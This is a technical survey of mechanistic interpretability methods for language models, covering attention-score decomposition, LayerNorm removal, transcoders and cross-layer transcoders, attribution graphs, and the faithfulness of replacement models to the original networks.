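A single label for an attention head's behavior can cover several mechanisms. When "Aunt Mary Sue" replaced "Aunt Sally", features for "Mary" on the query side interacted with features for "the token after Mary" on the key side. Features for names of aunts and uncles interacted separately with their counterparts. The cross terms were weak, so the attention score was roughly the sum of these two independent matches and several smaller ones.

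On the multiple-choice prompt, heads that carried the answer responded to "correct answer" features on the key side. The constant term in the query gave these heads a general tendency to attend to correct answers, which was stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening the "correct answer" features on the tokens of (B) and adding them to the tokens of another option shifted the model's answer. How the model determines which answer is correct remains unknown, because the relevant inputs are error nodes, the parts of the activations that the features fail to reconstruct.

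Kamath and colleagues found that when the model is asked a yes-or-no question such as whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two fit together, and others do so when they clash. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's color and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of this. Strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature in the attention heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

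Part of this last finding does not depend on the choice of features, because rotating the axes leaves the eigenvalues of $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ unchanged. These eigenvalues are mostly positive for the heads that detect a fit and mostly negative for those that detect a clash. A direction with a positive eigenvalue raises the score when it is present on both the query and key sides.

The method explains attention scores better than it explains attention weights. A position can receive a large weight because its own score is high or because something lowered the scores at other positions. The feature pairs at those other positions contain that information, but researchers still have to look for the important suppressing effects by hand. The method also does not account for rotary position embeddings, which the features do not represent.

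### Replacement heads and sparser attention

Some of the difficulty may come from the heads rather than from softmax. In attention superposition, one behavior is spread over several heads, and one head contributes to several behaviors. A single head's scores can therefore be misleading, much like the activations of a single polysemantic neuron.

*Progress on Attention*, a report on preliminary work at Anthropic by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, gives evidence for this from an 18-layer model. They trained features that each move information using a weighted mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, they needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features were harder to interpret.

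Jermyn and colleagues also tried to rebuild a head's attention pattern from a short list of feature pairs, followed by a softmax. Each query feature could interact with only one key feature. They struggled to reach even a normalized error of 0.25 with far fewer active pairs than the head has dimensions. About 1,000 features for induction accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more did not help. They suspect that no reasonable number of such one-to-one pairs can reproduce attention patterns, though they do not rule out problems with their training setup. The exact split into all pairs always exists, but this result suggests that there is often no short version of it.

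He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced whole attention layers with a design called Lorsa, which has thousands of heads, only a few of them active at a time. Each head reads one direction from earlier positions and writes one direction to the current one. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 heads replace the original 32, with 128 active per token. The queries and keys still need many dimensions. Performance fell when the researchers made them smaller, so they kept the original size and had groups of heads share the same queries and keys.

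About a quarter of the Lorsa heads corresponded to behavior spread over several of the original heads. On automated interpretability tests in Pythia-160M, the Lorsa heads did about as well as sparse autoencoder features. In Llama-3.1-8B, given the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads carry the first number to the final position. One is active if the number is between 27 and 43, another if its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and the third if its last digit is 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 activates all three.

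Lorsa simplifies what each head moves, but each head still has a softmax, so its attention weights depend on every position. Researchers again use feature pairs to explain these weights. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public tool that draws graphs of Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs combine transcoders with Lorsa and list the main query and key features behind each Lorsa head's attention.

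Another approach changes the model so that there is less attention to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) multiplied each attention weight in existing models by a learned gate of 0 or 1, then trained the models to set as many gates as possible to 0 while keeping the loss near a target. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections between positions, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with 3.48 originally. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, with a target of 2.29 compared with 2.25 originally.

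They then trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, on both versions of GPT-2. Explaining 90% of the attention behind an average edge in an attribution graph took 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse version than in the ordinary one. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse version accounted for most of the effect of "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the ordinary model.

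Draye and colleagues say this example agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found for a similar French prompt, but the agreement is loose. In the sparse GPT-2, features for "opposite" mainly affected the keys, whereas Kamath and colleagues changed Haiku's answer by suppressing such features in the queries. The sparse model has also learned new attention patterns, so its circuits are only indirect evidence about those in the original model. Because the gates come after the softmax, a position with a closed gate still adds to the sum that normalizes the weights of the open positions.

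### Normalization

The matrix $W$ that follows an RMSNorm can absorb the norm's learned gains $g$, since $W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$ is a single matrix. The remaining division by the root mean square commutes with every rotation.

LayerNorm does single out one direction, because subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. But the subtraction is linear, so neighboring matrices can absorb it too.

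The division still couples features. Suppose we scale lengths so that every normalized vector has length 1. A feature of size 3 then comes out as 1 when it is alone. If a perpendicular feature of size 4 is also present, the vector has length 5, so the two features come out as 0.6 and 0.8. Their ratio is still 3 to 4, just as softmax preserves the ratio between two positions' weights. But the first feature is now 40% smaller than it was alone, because of a feature that may be unrelated to it.

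If a feature is perpendicular to the rest of the vector and accounts for a share $p$ of its squared length, removing the feature multiplies everything else by $1/\sqrt{1-p}$. This is an increase of 0.5% when $p$ is 1%, and of 25% for the feature of size 3 in the example, where $p$ is 36%. Freezing the divisor ignores this increase, but that seems harmless if each feature is a small part of the stream.

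Even a small change in the divisor can matter because it rescales everything else. Suppose one component adds 0.2 to the score of the next token and the rest of the stream adds 20. Removing the component lowers the score by 0.2, but if the smaller divisor increases the rest of the stream's contribution by 0.5%, the score rises by 0.1. The component's true effect is then 0.1, half of what we would calculate by holding the divisor fixed.

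The divisor also affects the split of attention scores, which is exact only for vectors that have already been normalized. For features in the residual stream before normalization, every contribution to a score is divided by one factor for the query position and another for the key position, and each factor depends on all the features at its position. Kamath and colleagues linearize the normalization to get around this.

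### Removing LayerNorm

Fine-tuning can remove the division from a model. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) replaced the divisors in GPT-2 small with constants. This is a larger change than freezing the divisors for one input, because the same constant has to serve every input. Replacing the divisors one at a time worked, with some training after each step, but replacing them all at once broke the model beyond repair. The procedure used about 500 million tokens and took two hours on one GPU. On web text similar to GPT-2's training data, the resulting model had a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a control that had the same training but kept LayerNorm.

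Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They added a penalty that encourages vectors at different positions to have similar sizes, because an earlier version without it did not work on the larger models. The table compares their results with the same kind of control.

| Model | Loss on web text, control | Loss on web text, no LayerNorm | Difference |
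|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Training for longer did not close the gap. A constant divisor works well on familiar text but can fail badly on unfamiliar text. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, against 2.44 for the original. A small number of sequences caused the increase, since the median was nearly unchanged (1.09 against 1.01). After Baroni and colleagues filtered out sequences with tokens that never occur in the web text, such as certain control characters, the average was 2.40 against 2.37.

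They then tested two attribution methods on GPT-2 small. Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's output by the final matrix, with the last divisor frozen, to estimate its direct effect on the next token's score. For attention heads, the estimates were off by 49% of the average true effect in the original model and 58% in the control. Without LayerNorm the error was exactly zero, because the path from each head to the output is then linear. Part of the error in the original may be harmless, since raising the scores of all tokens equally does not change the model's predictions.

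Across 480 prompts for the indirect-object task, attribution patching's errors on the residual stream were about the same with and without LayerNorm. This suggests that the errors come from the other nonlinear steps rather than from normalization, which some researchers had blamed. It also suggests that relevance propagation's improvement on attribution patching in GPT-2 may have been due more to its rule for GELU than to its rule for normalization.

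Heimersheim concluded from the small loss in performance that the common practice of linearizing LayerNorm probably does not hide important behavior. The later experiments give at least one exception. GPT-2 Medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which have large output weights but affect all tokens' scores about equally. They can make the final vector longer, which increases LayerNorm's divisor, shrinks the differences between the tokens' scores and makes the prediction less confident. Linearizing LayerNorm freezes the divisor, so these neurons would appear to do almost nothing. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of the three strongest such neurons with their averages, the original model's loss rose, while the loss of the model without LayerNorm did not change. The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident, with an average prediction entropy (a measure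 of uncertainty) of 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original.

Removing LayerNorm also changes other internal quantities. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first position of a text is normally almost ten times as long as those at other positions, and 55% of the heads give that position at least 30% of their attention. Without LayerNorm, the vector is about as long as the others, and the share of such heads falls to 45%. Heimersheim proposed the modified GPT-2 as a model that researchers could try to understand completely, and left open whether their findings would also hold for the original.

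## Replacing the MLP with a sparse layer

Freezing the attention patterns and the normalization divisors makes every path between two MLPs linear, but an explanation in terms of features still has to account for the MLPs, which are nonlinear. Transcoders avoid this problem by replacing each MLP with a new layer whose neurons are the features. The activation function then acts on each feature separately, but the new layer may compute its output differently from the MLP it replaces.

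### Tracing a feature through an MLP

Take a sparse autoencoder feature with direction $d$ before a classic MLP, and another feature with encoder vector $r$ after it. If we strengthen the first feature slightly, the input that the second receives through the MLP changes at the rate

$$\sum_i (r\cdot o_i)\;\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)\;(w_i\cdot d),$$

where $w_i$ and $o_i$ are the input and output weights of neuron $i$. The outer factors are fixed, but the slope in the middle depends on the whole input $x$. Because feature directions typically combine very many neurons, a large share of the 3,072 terms in a GPT-2 small MLP can matter.

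Even with only two neurons, one feature's effect on another can depend on the input. Suppose the outer factors multiply to 1 for one ReLU neuron and to −1 for another. The first feature then strengthens the second if only the first neuron is on, weakens it if only the second neuron is on, and has no effect if both are on or both are off. Averaging the effect over many inputs gives a single number that may be wrong for all of them.

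### Transcoders

The transcoder that Dunefsky and colleagues trained is itself an MLP with ReLU neurons, but a much wider one:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

For GPT-2 small it had 24,576 features per layer, eight times the number of neurons. Training minimizes

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i(x).$$

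This is the sparse autoencoder loss with the MLP's output as the target, and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty.

Let $e_i$ be the encoder vector of feature $i$, which determines when it activates, and $d_i$ its decoder vector, which it adds to the output. Because layers only add to the residual stream, the input to a feature $j$ in a later transcoder is a sum with one term for each earlier component. At the same token position, feature $i$ directly contributes

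$$z_i(x)\,(d_i\cdot e_j).$$

The first factor is the feature's activation on this input. The second is a fixed weight that we can calculate without running the model. If the Polish-surname feature has an activation of 6 and the fixed weight is 0.2, it adds 1.2 to the later feature's input. (Normalization also rescales each contribution, by a factor that Dunefsky and colleagues treat as constant.)

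The fixed weights help to answer the earlier question of whether an English surname would have the same effect as a Polish one. For one feature in the seventh layer of GPT-2 small, the two first-layer features with the largest fixed weights responded to Eastern European surnames and to English ones such as Burnett and Hawkins. Dunefsky and colleagues found this while working out what a ninth-layer feature did, without reading any of the text that activated it. The ninth-layer feature's other inputs pointed to years, an opening parenthesis and a semicolon, so they guessed that it responded to semicolons in citations. The text that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

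Fixed weights are harder to interpret without such a starting point, because every feature has a fixed weight to every later feature, including features it never occurs with. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest positive weights in their replacement layers connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Weighting each connection by how strongly the two features are active together made the lists of connections more readable, but the result then depends on the data again.

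In a transcoder, ReLU acts on each feature separately because the features are the layer's neurons. Earlier features can still interact if they feed the same later feature. If two of them contribute 1 each and the later feature needs 1.5 to activate, they can activate it only together. But this interaction happens at a single known threshold rather than across thousands of neurons.

The approximation loses some accuracy. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small assigns higher probability to numbers above 37 as the next token. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the most variable transcoder features or neurons in one important MLP. With fewer than 24 units, the features preserved this behavior better than the neurons did. Adding the 24th feature caused a sharp drop in performance, and even the complete transcoder did not fully match the original MLP.

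In their comparisons on three models, transcoders gave at least as good a tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy as sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, although they had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders. Shi and colleagues contrast this with the Gemma Scope release, where transcoders did worse in all six of the Gemma 2 2B layers tested. Transcoders have the harder task, because an autoencoder takes as input the same output it has to reconstruct.

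### Features that write to several layers

Models often repeat a computation over several layers to strengthen a signal, and separate transcoders then need a similar feature in each layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets one feature write to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues compute the feature activations in layer ℓ from the residual stream $x^{\ell}$, and then add up the contributions to each MLP output $y^{\ell}$:

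$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. All the layers train together on the loss

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert\hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell,i}\tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big).$$

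Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature $i$. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty approximates the number of active features.

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced the chain to features in the first layer. In a pair of graphs for one analogy about capitals, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps long with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT.

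A cross-layer transcoder shortens paths but requires more parameters. For an 18-layer research model with 17 MLPs, it needs 153 decoder matrices instead of 17. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU.

### The local replacement model

Replacing all the MLP outputs with the CLT's outputs gives a replacement model. Its errors accumulate from layer to layer, and the largest replacement model for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. As Barez and colleagues describe, this local model reuses the attention patterns and normalization statistics from the original model's run on that prompt, and it adds a correction in each layer. The correction is the part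 of the MLP output that the CLT missed, $y^{\ell}-\hat y^{\ell}$, held constant at each token position.

On the chosen prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same residual stream and output as the original. This match is by construction, as it was for Golden's frozen matrices. The model is still nonlinear because its features can switch on and off, and every nonlinearity occurs at the threshold of a single feature.

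An attribution graph shows how this model produces its output. Its nodes are active features, token embeddings, error nodes (the corrections) and possible next tokens. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, its edge to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1}\big(d_s^{\ell}\big)^{\top}J_{\ell}\,e_t.$$

The source feature writes the vector $d_s^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$ per unit of activation. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ carries the target's encoder vector $e_t$ back to the source's position through residual connections and frozen attention heads. Edges from embeddings and error nodes have the same form, with the embedding or the error node's correction replacing the feature's output.

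The target reads the residual stream through a dot product. The stream is a sum of embeddings, feature outputs, corrections and attention outputs, and with frozen patterns the attention outputs are linear in the earlier terms. The target's input before its threshold is therefore an exact sum of edges, leaving out constant terms:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}.$$

Take a target feature with a threshold of 1.6 and four sources:

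| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Feature B | 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Token embedding | | | 0.3 |
| Error node | | | 0.4 |

The edges sum to 1.9, so the target is active with strength 1.9. Without feature A, the sum is −0.1, so the target switches off and its activation falls by 1.9, slightly less than A's edge of 2.0. Without the error node, the sum is 1.5, just below the threshold, so the target is active only because of a part of the computation that the features do not explain.

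The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. The pruned graph has about a tenth as many nodes and explains about 20% less of the model's behavior. They then group similar features by hand.

### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which promotes answers ending in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95.

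The layer's form makes the intermediate feature for "6 + 9" necessary. Suppose a single feature tried to detect sums of 5 directly from two digits. Its input before the threshold is a term for the first digit plus a term for the second, so the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the threshold is the same for every input, a feature that is active on both sums of 5 must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, or both.

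A bilinear unit does not have this limitation, because it multiplies its two factors. Some of the structure in a graph may therefore come from the replacement layer's form instead of the original model's. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* objects more generally that transcoders have a different functional form from the network, so it is hard to relate their explanations to the network's weights and nonlinearities, or to predict how the network will behave on a different kind of data.

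The approach has nevertheless spread beyond language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders for the 32 MLPs it studied in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell]. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that cross-layer and separate transcoders performed similarly in an image model, and both did worse when they replaced all layers for all tokens. Among language models, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) used transcoders to compare models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for training CLTs and drawing attribution graphs.

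### Same output, different mechanism

Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement computes its output in the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues measure it by changing both models' internal activations in the same way and comparing the effects on later layers. They note that even a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with zero error on its training data might compute a different function, and so fail on other inputs.

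A test with known neurons shows that a transcoder with low error can find much of a layer's structure but still miss some of it. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model with 8,192 neurons in each MLP, of which only the eight most active write to the output. They then trained a transcoder on one layer with the same width and sparsity, so it could in principle have copied the layer exactly. Its normalized error was only 0.01, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output vector and the closest transcoder vector was 0.709. A sparse autoencoder reached 0.465, and random directions would score about 0.24.

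### The absolute-value experiment

Olah constructed a case in which the difference in mechanism is easy to see. The original layer computes the absolute value of each input with two ReLU neurons:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each input is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly these neurons.

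Olah then made one data point recur, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. With this point making up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature of the form

$$p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x - b),$$

which recognizes $p$ and outputs $p$. The features for the first three inputs also changed, so that they no longer activated on the repeated point. The original layer treats $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder had memorized something that the original had not.

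With λ = 1 and $b = 2$, the memorizing feature outputs exactly $p$ when the input is $p$, since $p\cdot x$ is 3. Suppose the feature for the first input has become $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3)$, and the features for the second and third inputs have changed in the same way. All three are then off at $p$, and each still works when its input occurs alone. But on $(1, 1, 0, \dots)$, the transcoder outputs 0.4 for each of the first two coordinates instead of 1. If such combinations are rare in training, the error hardly affects the loss.

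Olah found that memorization depended on the product of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty. This is because the original solution needs three active features on $p$, while the memorizing solution needs one. If $p$ makes up 5% of the data, memorizing it saves 0.1 active features per input on average. This saving is negligible if $p$ isn't repeated, and it only reduces the loss if there is a sparsity penalty.

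Language models probably memorize some of their training data, so a faithful transcoder should have features for that data. But a memorizing feature looks the same whether the model memorized the data or only the transcoder did. Olah presents the work as a preliminary note, and its data is far simpler than text. He also notes that a transcoder has limited freedom to diverge from the original model, because it has to match the original's activations after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory must agree after every step probably use the same algorithm.

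### Jacobian matching

At $p$, the original layer and the memorizing feature give the same output but respond differently to small changes. If $x_1$ rises slightly, the original changes only $y_1$, whereas the memorizing feature changes $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ equally. On these three coordinates, with the weights above, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

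Olah therefore proposed adding the squared difference between the Jacobians to the training loss. Computing whole Jacobians would be expensive, but random vectors $v$ give the same quantity on average:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F^2 = K\;\mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}v-J_{\text{TC}}v\rVert^2.$$

The left side is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries, which is 6 for the matrices above. The constant $K$ depends on the distribution of $v$, and is 1 if the entries of $v$ are independent standard normal variables.

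The additional term removed the memorizing feature in the absolute-value experiment, but the features for the three inputs remained slightly distorted. Jacobians are a sensible target because they do not depend on arbitrary details such as the order of the neurons.

A transcoder can satisfy the new term without becoming more faithful. For example, a feature that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(100x - 99.99)$ has a slope of 100 at $x = 1$ but an activation of only 0.01. Such a feature can change the Jacobian greatly while adding almost nothing to the output or to a penalty on total activation. A penalty closer to a count of active features, such as the tanh version, reduces this problem.

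Even a faithful transcoder should perhaps not match the MLP's Jacobian exactly. Suppose a model in superposition spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other features. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for the active feature and nine small ones for the others. Matching the small ones would make the transcoder reproduce interference between features as if it were part of the mechanism. This argument is plausible, but it assumes superposition and does not determine how much mismatch to accept.

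Ordinary transcoders are not a close match. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the two Jacobians in a layer of Gemma 3 4B.

### A circuit that skips a step

A cross-layer transcoder can diverge more freely from the network's computation than a separate transcoder for each layer can, because an early feature can write the result of a later step directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (February 2026, later at the machine learning conference ICML) demonstrates this with a network that has hand-set weights. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true.

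The first layer has four neurons:

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If a and b differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same holds for $g$ and $h$. The second layer combines them into

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. All nine values have their own directions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

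The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 inputs, and both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. In the separate transcoders, the second layer read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as in the original. In the CLT, with enough sparsity pressure, no second-layer feature was active, and eight first-layer features produced the outputs of both layers. Four of them detected the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and the other four each detected that one XOR was false.

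This works because the final answer can be computed in one step. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other fifteen. On that input to the original, $e$ and $g$ are both 1, so $i$ is 1. Setting $e$ to zero before the second layer changes $i$ to 0, which shows that the original does use two steps. The CLT's circuit has no connection from $e$ to $i$, so it wrongly implies that this change would have no effect.

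### The incentive in the sparsity penalty

The loss is lower when reconstruction is accurate and activations are sparse, and an extra decoder vector adds little penalty once a feature is active. In CLTs that only limit the number of active features, it adds none. In the version of Ameisen and colleagues, the penalty depends on the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined together. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt N$, whereas the vectors of $N$ separate features would have a total length of $N$.

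The tanh function increases the advantage. With all activations and the constant $c$ equal to 1, a feature that writes to four layers has a penalty of tanh(2), or 0.96, while four features that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 3.05. Merging four copies of the same feature therefore lowers the penalty, as intended, but skipping a genuine intermediate step can lower it just as much.

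The researchers suggest penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately and adding up the penalties, though they had not tested this. A reader who tried something similar on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were distributed across the layers. Another suggestion is to let features write only to the next few layers. That would prevent long shortcuts, but a feature could still skip a step within its range.

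### GPT-2 and Gemma 2

To look for the same effect in language models, the researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. The separate transcoders, which were also trained jointly, had similar numbers of active features in every layer. In attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, features in the first two layers of a CLT accounted for nearly all the contributions to the predicted token, whereas with separate transcoders the contributions were spread fairly evenly across the layers.

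Both results fit the theory but do not confirm it. A CLT that correctly merges repeated features would also have more activity in early layers. The Gemma comparison used existing transcoders from two different projects, so differences in how they were trained may also explain part of the result.

One case study examined Gemma 2 2B, which has memorized the MIT software license and correctly continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". With separate transcoders, the graph contained features for lists of present-tense verbs and features that promote forms of "sell". The verb features activated at the expected position in 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists, and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a license the researchers had invented.

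The researchers found no counterpart to these verb features in the CLT's graph, which suggested that the model simply looks up a memorized text. The interventions are good evidence that the verb features play a real role in the model. But they do not show that all CLTs skip such steps, and one reader objected that this CLT might have missed a single feature. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot be certain which graph is right without a known circuit.

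Shabalin and Piotrowski add preliminary evidence from two other public CLTs. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They think this suggests the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly merges neurons from several layers might also resemble each of them only loosely.

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed the risk in their Copenhagen example. With separate transcoders, features for Copenhagen activated features for Denmark, and the two groups then strengthened each other over several layers. The CLT's graph did not show this mutual strengthening. If it also happens in the original model, the CLT's shorter graph is easier to read but mechanistically unfaithful.

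### Is faithfulness more than correct prediction?

In the comments on the Boolean experiment, one reader argued that faithfulness is about whether a replacement behaves correctly on new kinds of input, and suggested testing the CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1. Such a test could distinguish the original circuit from a one-step version with four features like $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$, one for each input that makes the expression true. The two circuits agree on all 16 inputs made up of 1s and −1s. But on the input (2, −1, 1, 1), the original gives $e = 2$ and $g = h = 0$, so $i = 1$, while the one-step version gives 0.

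One of the researchers agreed that a faithful replacement should behave similarly on other inputs, but argued that similar behavior is not enough to make it faithful. Two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly using different circuits, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. The reader did not want to argue about the definition and cared about unfaithfulness only where it led to wrong predictions on unusual inputs.

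Another reader asked whether it mattered that the CLT used one layer if that layer could do the whole task. The researcher replied that a CLT is supposed to show how the original network solved the task, and that network used two steps.

The perturbation test used by Ameisen and colleagues addresses much of this disagreement. It can distinguish the two multiplication programs, because changing a running total halfway through repeated addition has an effect with no equivalent in the school method. That difference matters to someone who wants to change the model's internal activations or check whether it performed an intermediate step, but not to someone who only wants to predict outputs on new inputs.

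## Staying with neurons or with weights

A trained replacement layer may compute its output differently from the MLP it replaces. Researchers can avoid this risk by keeping the MLP and describing it in the neuron basis, where its activation function acts. They can also describe the network through its own weights and leave every nonlinear step unchanged.

### The argument for neurons

Leaving out constant terms, the output of a classic MLP is exactly

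$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(w_i\cdot x)\,o_i.$$

An MLP's output, written as a sum over its neurons, has the same form as a transcoder's output, but it needs no training and leaves no error node. With attention and normalization frozen, neuron $i$ directly adds $\sigma(w_i\cdot x)\,(o_i\cdot w_j)$ to the input of a later neuron $j$ at the same token position. Neuron $j$'s activation function then acts on a single number. In a gated MLP, contributions to the gate and to the value it multiplies add up separately.

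The argument assumes that neurons are interpretable enough, meaning that only a manageable number of them matter for any one behavior and that researchers can say what each one does. The sum above is exact even when the neurons are polysemantic, but it then explains little.

### Circuits of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how many neurons a simple behavior needs. They used subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. For each of four sentence patterns, they scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, set all the others to their average activations, and measured the difference $m$ between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms on 40 new pairs. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$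 is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average. If the whole model has a difference of 4, the circuit 3.8 and the averaged model 0, the faithfulness is 0.95. Completeness is the same fraction after averaging the circuit's neurons and keeping the rest, so a perfect circuit has a completeness of 0.

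Earlier comparisons often used the MLP's output, which is in the coordinates of the residual stream, as the neuron baseline. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations just before $W_{\text{out}}$, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients as the scoring method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Relevance propagation closed this gap. About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Switching to relevance propagation helped autoencoders trained on MLP outputs only slightly and did not help those trained on the residual stream.

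Part of the apparent advantage of learned features therefore came from how researchers had ranked the neurons. The size of a circuit is only an upper limit on how many neurons the behavior needs, since a better ranking might find a smaller circuit. Agreement is also an easy case, because the answer depends on a single distinction. The connections were much less sparse than the neurons. Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons to get a faithfulness above 80%.

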